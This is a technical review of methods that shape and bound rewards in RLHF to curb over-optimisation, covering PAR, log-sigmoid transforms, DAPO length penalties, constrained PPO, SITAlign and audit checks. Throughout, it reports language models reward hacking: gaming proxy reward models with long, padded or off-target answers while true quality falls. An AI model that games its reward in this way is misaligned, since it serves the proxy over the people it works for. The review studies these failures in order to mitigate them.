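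They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models with 220 million parameters. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates at every KL divergence they examined, as judged by both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. Models trained on the transformed rewards were also less likely to format answers as lists or tell people to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer, two habits that the reward models scored too highly.

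Comparing policies at equal divergence was sensible because levelling off shrinks the rewards, so the same KL penalty holds the policy closer to its starting point. Without this precaution, a designer could mistake the effect of a relatively stronger penalty for the effect of a better-shaped reward function. Using the larger reward model as the judge is less reassuring, because it was trained on the same preference data as the small ones and may share any fault that comes from the data.

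### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, dropped the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses

u = σ(r − r_ref)

averaged over one or more reference answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the old one. PAR follows two design principles. The reward should have limits, and it should rise quickly at first and then gradually level off.

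One argument for limiting rewards is that it makes training more stable. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a second network called a critic to predict future reward, and updates the policy according to whether the result exceeds the prediction. Very large rewards make prediction harder, and bad predictions lead to erratic updates. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With the γ of 0.999 they used for PPO, this limit is one million, so the guarantee is weak in practice. Their measurements are stronger evidence, because the critic's errors were visibly smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

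The second principle is based on the range in which they found optimisation to be safe. The reward model's preference for the new answers matched an independent judge's fairly well up to about 0.8, and less well beyond that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points over the reference answer, so the sigmoid flattens roughly where the scores become unreliable.

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on about 33,000 examples. They compared PAR with raw scores and seven other defences, using DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, as the judge. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 judged how often the answers beat those of the model before reinforcement learning, with an adjustment for length. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, it graded answers from 0 to 10.

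| Reward | Win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM: average of several reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN: reward model that separates quality from length | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg: regularised reward model | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Meanstd: score standardised by running mean and spread | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
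| Clip: score kept within one standard deviation of running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax: score rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score badly degraded the model. In one run, when asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, it praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length and never compared the prices.

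The clipping result is the most instructive for designing a range, because clipping limits the reward and still failed completely. A likely reason is that its limits follow the running average, so they rise with the policy's scores, whereas PAR compares each answer with answers from a fixed policy. Moving limits can't be the whole explanation, because Minmax's limits also move and it came second. However, Minmax's limits can only widen, which shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty.

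The log-sigmoid did much worse here than in Wang and colleagues' own experiments. The models, data and judges all differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. One possible cause is that the log-sigmoid limits the reward only from above, so a very bad answer can still receive a large negative reward.

Some of PAR's advantage may also come from the scale of its rewards rather than their shape. PAR's rewards never exceed 1, while raw scores can reach several points, so a KL coefficient of 0.005 restrains a policy trained with PAR more strongly. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Fu and colleagues didn't match the policies by divergence. In a separate test with raw scores, they raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, which lowered the proxy score and improved the win rate. Simple caps such as min(r, 5) had a similar effect.

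But the shape of the function seems to matter. Fu and colleagues tried a steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference, σ(3(r − r_ref − 3)), which is close to a strict threshold at 3. At the start of training, its slope is nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The model learned slowly at first, then began reward hacking after the reward rose abruptly. Expressing "good enough" as a sharp step is likely to cause both problems.

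Further experiments covered four models and several training algorithms, using a dataset of about 43,000 examples and GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO, training on raw scores led to reward hacking in Gemma2-2B, and to hacking followed by collapse in Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. PAR avoided these failures in all three models. Qwen3-4B-Base stayed stable with either reward. Under A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B ended with a win rate of 0.40 on raw scores and about 0.74 with PAR.

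The benefit was smaller under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. When Llama3.1-8B was trained with raw scores, its win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while its proxy score kept rising. Training with PAR produced the same pattern, but the win rate ended near 0.62. Qwen3-4B-Base did slightly better with raw scores (0.84) than with PAR (0.81).

PAR also does little to raise a model's peak win rate during training. It mainly keeps the win rate high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. When Fu and colleagues doubled the length of training, the win rates for Minmax and WARM fell, while PAR's stayed high. Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, was often competitive and sometimes better, reaching about 0.74 on Llama3.1-8B.

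Almost all of these win rates come from AI judges. Two of the authors checked 200 comparisons by hand and found win rates of 70.0% and 71.5% for PAR-trained models, close to the 68.5% GPT-5-nano gave, though they agreed with it on only about three-quarters of individual examples. They checked only models trained with PAR, so their check is some evidence of the judge's reliability but doesn't directly compare PAR with raw scores.

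### Flat regions and group normalisation

A reinforcement learning algorithm tries several actions and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every action earns the same reward, the algorithm has no basis for changing the policy.

A flat reward is intended above a cap, but outside a target range it can leave an agent unable to learn how to reach the range. Suppose a heating controller earns 1 between 19 and 21 degrees and 0 otherwise. If it starts at 35 degrees and tries only temperatures between 33 and 37, it earns 0 every time and never learns whether to heat or cool the room. A band penalty with k = 1 subtracts 1 for each degree outside the range, giving −12 at 33 degrees, −14 at 35 and −16 at 37, so the controller learns to cool the room.

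A sigmoid has a milder version of the same problem. Its slope is 0.25 at the reference score but about 0.0025 6 points below it. PAR mostly avoids this because the policy starts as the reference policy, so its first answers score close to the reference answers. The log-sigmoid has a slope of nearly 1 far below the reference, so it is the better choice for a model that starts with very poor answers.

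Normalisation can cause the opposite problem, by restoring pressure that the designer meant to remove. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training favours it:

Aᵢ = (uᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

Here uᵢ is the shaped reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two answers earn 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If they earn 0.99 and 1.00, the mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. The sigmoid made the difference between the rewards a hundred times smaller, but dividing by the standard deviation reverses that.

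This affects a sigmoid but not a hard cap, because two answers above a cap receive the same reward and so both get an advantage of zero. A designer who prefers a sigmoid could subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, or choose a larger ε. With ε at 0.1, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of about ±0.83, while rewards of 0.99 and 1.00 give about ±0.05.

Normalisation may be one reason why PAR helped less under GRPO. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO doesn't have. Their experiments don't separate the two explanations, which would require running GRPO with and without the division used in normalisation.

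### Length windows

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, provide some of the clearest practical examples of ranges, because length is easy to measure exactly and both extremes are bad. Very long answers use a lot of compute and may hit a hard limit before reaching a conclusion, while very short ones may leave out necessary steps.

DAPO, a training recipe that researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, uses a one-sided band penalty. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) carry no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens and stays there for longer answers. An answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point. Since a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, a correct answer with the full length penalty scores 0, which is still higher than the score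 for a short incorrect answer.

L1, a method that Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in the same year, puts a target length in the prompt. One version uses the reward

1 if the answer is correct (otherwise 0) − α · |target − length|

With α at 0.0003, a correct answer that misses its target length by 500 tokens earns 0.85. It would have to miss by more than 3,333 tokens to earn less than a wrong answer of exactly the target length. A second version treats the requested length as a maximum and gradually reduces the reward for a correct answer as its length approaches and exceeds that maximum.

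The first version's target is a range of zero width, which can make small differences in length matter too much when rewards are normalised within a group. Suppose that a group has two correct answers, of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, and the target is 1,000. Their rewards are 1 and 0.997, which normalisation turns into advantages of +1 and −1. Training then favours the first answer as strongly as it would favour a correct answer over an incorrect one. If lengths within 100 tokens of the target carried no penalty, both answers would earn the same reward and training would favour neither. DAPO's flat region has this effect for any two correct answers under 16,384 tokens. The problem returns just above that limit, because correct answers of 16,300 and 16,500 tokens earn 1 and 0.97, which normalisation again turns into +1 and −1.

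When all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update, and the computation spent on it is wasted. DAPO discards prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples others until the batch is full.

A length window limits only length and does not fix flaws in the rest of the reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. A model can exploit a length target, for example, by padding a short answer.

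### Homeostatic goals and concave combination

Levelling off is also useful when an agent has several goals. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta distinguish two kinds of goal that need differently shaped reward functions. Homeostatic goals resemble an animal's need to keep its temperature or food intake within limits. Too much harms the goal itself, not just other goals, so a penalty for values outside a range suits them. Other goals, such as accumulating resources, have no natural upper limit but bring diminishing returns. For these they recommend a concave function, in which each additional unit adds less than the one before.

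Concave reward functions favour balance between goals. Suppose an agent can divide 10 units between two goals. If the reward is the sum of the two amounts, every division gives 10, and weighting one goal even slightly more makes it best to put all 10 units into that goal. If each goal instead contributes log(1 + amount), an even split gives 3.58 and putting everything into one goal gives 2.40.

The log-sigmoid is also concave, and Wang and colleagues used it to combine helpfulness with harmlessness. If judgements of the two qualities are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both. In their example, one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality, and another does so 45% of the time on the first quality and 99% on the second. The two answers have the same total raw score, but the transformed rewards imply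 that the balanced answer is about 1.8 times as likely to be good on both qualities.

This works almost like a threshold. A quality at its reference score contributes log 0.5, or −0.69, and no improvement can raise that contribution above zero. An answer exactly at the reference on both qualities therefore always scores higher than one more than about 1.1 points below the reference on harmlessness, however helpful the second answer is.

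Wang and colleagues compared this sum with weighted sums of raw scores, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted an answer as a success if it beat the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better both in reinforcement learning and in selecting the best of up to 191 samples. This advantage was already present at low KL divergence, where there is little reward hacking, so at least some of the gain came from better balance. The designer sets the balance by choosing the reference scores. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner and shifts optimisation towards the other.

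PAR's plain sigmoid doesn't have this property everywhere, because it is concave only above the reference score. Suppose both qualities are 2 points below their references. Their sigmoids add up to 0.24. Raising one quality to its reference while the other falls to 4 points below gives 0.52, so a sum of sigmoids would reward sacrificing one quality for the other. A sum of log-sigmoids scores the balanced answer higher, at −4.25 against −4.71. PAR's two design principles were meant for a single reward and may not carry over to several goals.

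Some goals are worth little without each other. Pihlakas and colleagues mention shoes, where an extra right shoe has almost no value without a left one. For such goals the natural reward is the smaller of the two amounts, a function that is also concave.

### BioBlue

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models respect such objectives when the objectives are explained to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each ran 10 episodes of 100 steps per task. At every step, the model saw the state of a simple simulation, its rewards and the full history, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

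In the simplest homeostatic task, the model decides how much to consume to keep a level near its target, while random changes push the level up or down. Each unit consumed earns 1 point. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target. Outside this range, the model loses 10 points for each unit of distance from the target itself, so the penalty jumps from 0 at a distance of 10 to 110 at a distance of 11. The prompt mentions a range without penalties but not its width, which the model can infer from the rewards.

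Both models mostly succeeded at this, but they often failed when they had two independent levels to regulate, usually after a period of sensible behaviour. In one episode, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then steadily consumed too much for the second, which finished 227 units too high. In another, its consumption accelerated, and at step 99 it consumed 325 units when the level was already more than 10,000 above the target. This brought 325 points for consumption and a penalty of 109,840 for the resulting level.

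The task with diminishing returns let the model collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals. Each goal gave a logarithmic reward, and a separate penalty applied to imbalance. Both models tended to concentrate on one goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one episode with fairly even choices but put everything into the first goal from step 11 on. By the last step, 10 more units of that goal earned less than 1 point, while 10 units of the neglected goal would have earned more than 6. The imbalance penalty was then 460 points per step. Adding a sentence about the benefits of balance to the prompt improved the results, but some episodes still failed in the same way.

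In the last task, a stock of potatoes grew back faster when the model left more in the ground. GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum but then harvested too little, often repeating a cycle of harvests such as two, three and four potatoes. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much, which slowed the regrowth.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that these failures are not truly specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), although they look like the behaviour of an agent that maximises a single unlimited number. The highest-scoring behaviour in each task was also the behaviour the researchers wanted, so the models gained nothing by departing from it. The researchers suggest several explanations, including the models' tendency to repeat patterns in their own recent actions, and training that simply adds up different rewards.

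The models also received the rewards only as text in the prompt, not in training. BioBlue therefore provides evidence that stating a range to a model doesn't ensure that the model stays within it, but not about whether training with a band penalty would reduce reward hacking. Pihlakas and Kuriakose expect that training with concave or homeostatic rewards would make models better at balancing goals, but they didn't test this. In the closest test, by Wang and colleagues, a concave combination of rewards produced more balanced answers, though in single replies rather than over 100 steps.

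It is also unclear how often the failures occur, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose report selected episodes and general patterns instead of overall failure rates. The paper's February 2026 revision still covers only the original two models, both from 2024, so its results may not hold for the much more capable agents released since.

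## Finding thresholds and enforcing them in language-model training

With a fixed band penalty, the designer must guess where the bounds should lie and how heavily to penalise results outside them. Constrained training removes the second guess by adjusting each penalty's weight according to how far the measure is from its bound. The bounds are harder to guess, because nobody knows in advance how high a reward model's score can go before it stops tracking quality.

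Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct test of finding and enforcing thresholds in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They estimated the proxy score at which true performance peaks, which they called the proxy point, and then trained language models to reach that score without exceeding it.

### The dialogue experiment

Moskovitz and colleagues used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read a snippet of conversation and wrote the next line. Two proxies compared its line with the original line. METEOR measures overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both lines in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise, so an average of 0.48 means that the intents matched 48% of the time.

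Human ratings would have been expensive, so Moskovitz and colleagues used the average of six other text metrics as a stand-in for the true objective. Three measured overlap with the original line and three measured diversity, including the size of the vocabulary. They chose the metrics so that over-optimisation would occur, not to model human preferences. The experiment can therefore show whether thresholds help once a proxy goes wrong, but not how often proxies go wrong in practice.

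They first trained the model on each proxy alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. In the main experiments they set the thresholds at 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

Looking at one proxy at a time can give the wrong thresholds, because training on one proxy may also move the other. Suppose that quality depends on two proxy scores, a and b, as follows:

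Q = 2a + 2b − a² − b² − ab

Raising either score improves quality at first. The last term lowers quality further when both scores are high, perhaps because both proxies favour the same stock phrases. If training on a alone also raises b half as fast, quality peaks when a reaches 0.86. Likewise, when training on b alone, quality peaks when b reaches 0.86. Setting both thresholds at 0.86 gives a quality of 1.22, whereas setting both at 0.67 would give the maximum of 1.33.

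To allow for this, Moskovitz and colleagues pooled the measurements from all their single-proxy runs and fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both proxies. The surface's highest point differed from the two separate peaks, and thresholds taken from it worked better in training. But the runs might not have passed through that point, so the estimate depends on the surface being accurate between the paths that training took. The surface was a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which can have 66 coefficients, so it could easily fit noise. Moskovitz and colleagues ignored regions with few measurements, a precaution they describe as purely heuristic.

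### How a Lagrange multiplier changes during training

A Lagrange multiplier is the weight on one constraint. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives a version for language models that starts every multiplier at zero and, after each batch of answers, applies

λ ← max{0, λ + η · (target − average score)}

where λ is the multiplier and η is a step size. Suppose the target is 0.48 and the step size is 5. If the average score is 0.44, the multiplier rises by 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the next policy update puts more emphasis on this measure. If the average is 0.50, the multiplier falls by 0.1. The designer doesn't have to know the right weight, only the target.

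Many developers already set a target KL divergence, raising the penalty β when the policy exceeds it and lowering β otherwise. Constrained training extends this approach to the reward scores.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a function to keep each multiplier within fixed limits, because unlimited multipliers tended to make training unstable. In their two best methods, the main objective was to stay close to the initial model. With two proxies, the weight on that objective was 2 minus the sum of the multipliers. For example, if the multipliers were 0.9 for intent and 0.3 for METEOR, the weight was 0.8. As the policy met its targets, the multipliers fell and this weight rose.

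### Four constrained variants

They compared ordinary PPO with four ways of using the thresholds, running each method with five random seeds:

| Method | Main objective | Use of thresholds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the proxies, with a KL limit | None | Worse than the two best methods |
| PPO-SAT | Minimise squared distance from the thresholds, with fixed weights | Hit each one | Worse than the two best methods |
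| All-PPO | Maximise a weighted sum of the proxies | Stay at or below each one | Met the limits, but training was unstable |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the initial model | Reach at least each one | Second best; intent kept rising past its threshold |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the initial model | Hit each one | Best at the end, by a small margin |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO differ in whether the multiplier can be negative. Under μ-PPO, the multiplier for intent shrinks towards zero once the intent score passes 0.48. This removes the pressure to raise the score but doesn't push it back down. If METEOR is still below its target and the two scores are correlated, training on METEOR can raise the intent score further past its proxy point. Under ξ-PPO, the multiplier can become negative, so training lowers a score that is too high.

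All-PPO also uses constraints to cap the scores, but its main objective is to raise them. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute All-PPO's instability to this conflict.

The best method therefore aimed at exact values, which are target ranges of zero width. The experiments did not include a wider band. If the main objective is to stay close to the initial model, a band of 0.46 to 0.50 would probably behave much like a threshold of 0.46, because a policy inside the band could stay closer to the initial model by drifting back to the lower edge. A band would matter more if some other reward pushed the score upwards.

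The comparison was reasonably fair, since Moskovitz and colleagues allowed ten preliminary runs to tune the weights for PPO and PPO-SAT, the same number they used to find the proxy points. When they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, ξ-PPO held its performance better, which is useful because a fixed weighting that works for one length of training may fail for another. But they did not include early stopping as a separate method, so the results don't show whether constraints work better than keeping the best checkpoint.

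Performance also depended on where the thresholds were set. Thresholds 10% lower, about 0.43 and 0.21, made performance rise faster at first but level off lower. Thresholds 10% higher, about 0.53 and 0.25, pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful, which hurt performance. This sensitivity is awkward because a proxy point estimated from a few noisy runs could plausibly be off by 10%.

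### Searching for proxy points during a single run

Ten preliminary runs may be practical for GPT-2, but not for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also searched for thresholds during training, using Nelder-Mead, a standard search method that compares a few points and moves towards the better ones.

With two proxies, the method keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. It trains the policy to reach each pair in turn and measures the policy's evaluation score. It then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs of intent and METEOR thresholds are (0.42, 0.18), (0.44, 0.20) and (0.46, 0.18), and the first scores worst. The midpoint of the others is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.20). If that pair does very well, the method tries a pair further in the same direction. If it does badly, the method tries (0.435,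 0.185), halfway between the midpoint and the worst pair.

This version performed well in one run of 256,000 steps, a fifth of the 1.28 million steps needed for ten preliminary runs of 128,000 each. In the example that Moskovitz and colleagues plot, the search settled on a local maximum, though other runs found the best point on the fitted surface. They caution that the region of achievable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle had a moderate chance of already containing a reasonable pair. A problem with many proxies would be a harder test.

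The search also uses the evaluation metric to steer training. If that metric has faults of its own, the search may select thresholds that exploit them. A final check with a different metric or human evaluators would guard against this.

### The same method with a learned reward model

METEOR and the intent classifier are simple measures that compare the model's text with a reference answer, but most developers use a learned reward model. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ξ-PPO with a learned reward model in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, as one of five baselines for their own method.

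They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. A larger reward model, based on Llama3-8B, supplied the "gold" scores. To find the proxy point, they trained several times with ordinary PPO and noted where the gold score began to fall. They used the most conservative of these points as the threshold to minimise the risk of over-optimisation.

The constraint held the proxy score near the threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that a proxy score alone may not be enough to show when over-optimisation begins. Training was also unstable, and answer length varied more unpredictably than under any other method they tested.

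Many policies share the same proxy score, so a policy can change during training while its score stays steady. The cleaning robot that spent 50 minutes on open floor and then idled had the same proxy score as the one that divided its hour more sensibly. Training toward a fixed score can therefore drift from good policies to bad ones without violating the constraint.

Dai and colleagues' own method limits which text the policy may produce. They trained the reward model both to score answers and to predict the next token in its training data. If the policy chooses a token to which this model gives a probability below 0.0001, the critic gives the result a very low value. This threshold applies to how familiar the text is to the reward model, rather than to the score. Across three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons when the answers contained only familiar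 tokens, and on 58% to 62% otherwise. Their method achieved the highest gold scores.

This result is less favourable to constrained training than the dialogue experiment's, although it isn't a clean replication. With a single reward model, there was no need to weight several proxies, which was one of the main purposes of the multipliers. Dai and colleagues also replaced the function that limits the multiplier with simple clipping, because the original reacted too slowly in their shorter training runs. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. A conservative threshold might explain a low final score, but not why the gold score kept moving after the proxy had settled.

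### Thresholds applied while the model writes

A designer can also enforce a threshold without retraining the model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which adjusts the probability of each token as the model generates text. SITAlign maximises a primary reward, such as helpfulness, subject to thresholds on secondary ones, such as harmlessness. The paper draws on Simon's idea of satisficing.

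To show that "good enough" is a sensible standard for harmlessness, the SITAlign team sampled answers from Zephyr-7B, an open language model, and scored them with a harmlessness reward model. The team divided the scores, which ran from −36 to 0, into six equal bins and used GPT-4 to judge whether the answers in each bin were harmless. The share of harmless answers rose with the score and exceeded 90% from −12 upwards, so the team set the threshold at −12. This is a practical way to interpret a scale with no natural zero, because it links scores to the share of answers judged harmless.

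At each step, SITAlign takes ten likely next tokens and estimates the rewards that a complete answer would earn after each. It then gives each token a probability proportional to

base probability × exp[(Q₁ + λQ₂) / β]

where Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimated primary and secondary rewards, λ is the multiplier for the threshold, and β limits the change from the base model. Because there isn't time to adjust λ gradually at every token, SITAlign approximates it with a formula.

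Suppose two tokens have equal base probabilities and β is 1. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −16, and the second has 1 and −8. Without a threshold, the model chooses the first token 73% of the time, for an average harmlessness of about −13.8. With λ at 0.125, the two tokens become equally likely and the average harmlessness is −12, which meets the threshold.

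Even so, half of those choices lead to an expected score of −16. The constraint applies to an average, while the 90% figure describes individual answers that score at least −12. A designer who wants nearly every answer to be harmless needs a stricter threshold, or one that applies to each answer.

The main comparison was with MOD, a decoding method that maximises a weighted combination of rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness exceeded MOD's by 22.3%, while SITAlign met its harmlessness constraint. MOD scored higher on harmlessness, so whether SITAlign did better overall depends on how much the extra harmlessness matters to the person who sets the threshold. Raising SITAlign's threshold made its answers only slightly more harmless and also made them less helpful.

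The SITAlign results are evidence that thresholds can help balance several rewards, but not that they prevent reward hacking. SITAlign still maximises its primary reward, and the experiments did not measure whether true quality fell as that reward rose. The paper leaves over-optimisation to future work.

### Targets stated as rates

Another way to avoid an arbitrary scale is to set the threshold on how often something happens. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) scores each attempt 1 if it violates a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average is the violation rate, so a threshold of 0.01 means at most 1% of attempts may break the rule.

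They adapted this approach to GRPO. Combining the reward and the penalties into one number before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation changes their effective weights. Suppose half of a group's answers are correct, so correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5. If half of the answers also break the rule, violations have the same standard deviation, and equal multipliers give both equal influence. If only one answer in ten breaks the rule, the standard deviation of violations is 0.3, and the rule has only 60% as much influence as correctness, even though the multipliers are still equal.

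Raising the multiplier on one rule also changes the influence of the reward and of every other rule, because it changes the standard deviation of the combined number. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardising each measure separately before applying the multipliers.

They compared the two versions in a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. The threshold for each violation was 1%. Standardising separately made training more stable. They also report better compliance in a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task, and task performance that was as good or better.

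Rare violations are another problem for this method. If 1% of answers break the rule, about 92% of groups of eight answers contain no violation, and those groups provide no information about how to avoid one. Larger groups, or prompts that tend to provoke violations, would help.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adds constraints to Direct Preference Optimization and reduces the number of models the designer must train from three to two. As in SITAlign, the constraint restricts one quality while training improves another, so the second quality is still open to reward hacking.

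### Targets that the policy cannot reach

If a target is too high for the policy to reach, the multiplier keeps rising. Suppose the designer sets a target of 0.55 for the average intent score, but the policy can reach only 0.50. With a step size of 5, the multiplier rises by 0.25 after every batch and reaches 10 after 40 batches. The rest of the objective then has very little effect, so training comes close to maximising the proxy, which the threshold was meant to prevent.

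Keeping the multipliers within limits doesn't solve this. In the formula from the dialogue experiment, if both multipliers are stuck at their maximum of 1, the weight on staying close to the initial model is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Moskovitz and colleagues saw this effect when they set the thresholds 10% too high. Setting a threshold too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, at least when it is a target to reach and not a limit.

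Two targets can also be achievable separately but not together. In an early version of the single-run search, Nelder-Mead proposed pairs such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. The two scores tended to rise together, so the policy could not reach such pairs and often spent most of a run trying. To fix this, Moskovitz and colleagues started the search near the initial model's own scores and limited each attempt to one-eighth of the total training steps.

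A threshold can also be impossible to meet during decoding. SITAlign chooses among ten candidate tokens, and their average score can't exceed the best one's score. If every candidate is likely to lead to a harmful answer, no multiplier will meet the threshold, and the system needs some other response, such as refusing.

If a multiplier keeps rising or stays at its limit during training, the policy usually can't meet the bound. The designer then has to relax the bound or decide which of two conflicting bounds matters more.

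### Oscillating weights

Even an achievable target can be hard to hold, because the score takes time to respond to the multiplier. Suppose the target is 0.48, the step size is 5, and a multiplier of 0.5 would hold the score steady. Each 0.1 above 0.5 adds 0.01 to the score at the next update. Training starts with a score of 0.44 and a multiplier of 0.5. By the third update, the score has reached 0.50, just above the target, but the multiplier has climbed to 1.0. The multiplier then starts to fall but stays above 0.5 for the next two updates, so the score keeps rising, to nearly 0.60. The score then falls well below the target, and the cycle repeats.

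The usual mathematical guarantee covers only the average over these updates. A score that swings between 0.38 and 0.58 averages to the target of 0.48, although the policy may never spend long near it. Moskovitz and colleagues found swings of this kind in All-PPO, and warn that averaging results over several seeds can hide them. They add that oscillation is worst when the threshold is in the middle of a measure's range. This is a problem for the approach because a proxy point is nearly always in the middle, above the initial score and below the highest score that training can reach.

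They reduced the problem by giving the multiplier updates very little momentum, so weights did not stay high after the policy met a target. A designer can also take smaller steps, or keep a checkpoint from when all scores were within bounds.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a guarantee about averages is of little use for a large language model, since developers can't average the parameters of all the policies that training passed through. It proposes a fixed penalty instead:

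λ · max(0, average cost − threshold)

This is a one-sided band penalty on the average cost. Its weight can't oscillate, but the designer again has to guess how large λ must be. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the adjustable multipliers and, as its title indicates, aims to guarantee that the final policy itself converges. Better convergence would help a policy stay at its target, but the designer would still have to choose the right target.

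### The cost of checking against the truth

All of these ways to set a threshold require some access to the true objective. Moskovitz and colleagues count this as a weakness of every method they tested, including ordinary PPO. Their evaluation metrics were free to compute, and Dai and colleagues' gold scores came from another model. With human judges, measuring each point on the curve would take time and money.

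Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, studied how to use a limited number of such checks. They trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. They checked some answers during training instead of using the checks to find a threshold on the proxy. Each checked answer received its gold score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

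They varied how often they checked answers while keeping the expected fine the same. Two AI judges preferred the model trained without checks to its starting point in 66.6% of comparisons. Checking 2% of answers with a large fine gave 67.2%, and checking 20% with a fine one-tenth the size gave 71.4%. The rarer checks probably did worse partly because a few enormous fines made the training signal erratic.

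Each run produced about 307,000 answers, so checking even 5% of them means judging more than 15,000. If each took a person one minute, the work would take about 256 hours. Developers who rely on human judgement could do this for an important model, but not for every experiment.

The same study raises a problem for the idea of a proxy point, because with the usual KL penalty the gold score didn't clearly fall. In one run it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising, so a designer looking for the point where true performance starts to drop would not have found one. By the end of that run, 39% of the gain in proxy score had no counterpart in the gold score, up from 7% at step 50. A threshold at the start of the plateau would not have improved the gold score, but it would have saved training time and kept the model from learning behaviors that only the proxy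 rewarded.

### Bounds that go stale

A designer chooses a bound by looking at one set of outputs, but training then changes the outputs. Wang and colleagues observed this with a version of their checks that targeted suspicious answers. It checked an answer whenever the main proxy scored it above a second proxy by more than a fixed amount, set so that 5% of the initial model's answers would qualify. The two proxies disagreed more as training went on, and the rule ended up checking 8.2% of answers.

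A small change can cause this. If the disagreement were normally distributed, raising its average by a quarter of a standard deviation would increase the share above the threshold from 5% to about 8%. Random checks used a fixed amount of resources and gave about the same improvement per check. Answers may also have clustered just below the fixed threshold, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance.

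That bound became more burdensome but not misleading. An outdated bound on the proxy score could do more harm. SITAlign's harmlessness threshold of −12 is based on answers that Zephyr-7B generated normally, and over 90% of those scoring at or above it were harmless. A system that steers its answers towards higher harmlessness scores may produce text that the reward model overrates, and then a smaller share of the answers that meet the threshold would be harmless. Dai and colleagues found the conditions for this in their experiments, where the share of answers containing unfamiliar tokens grew during training and the proxy was much less accurate on those answers.

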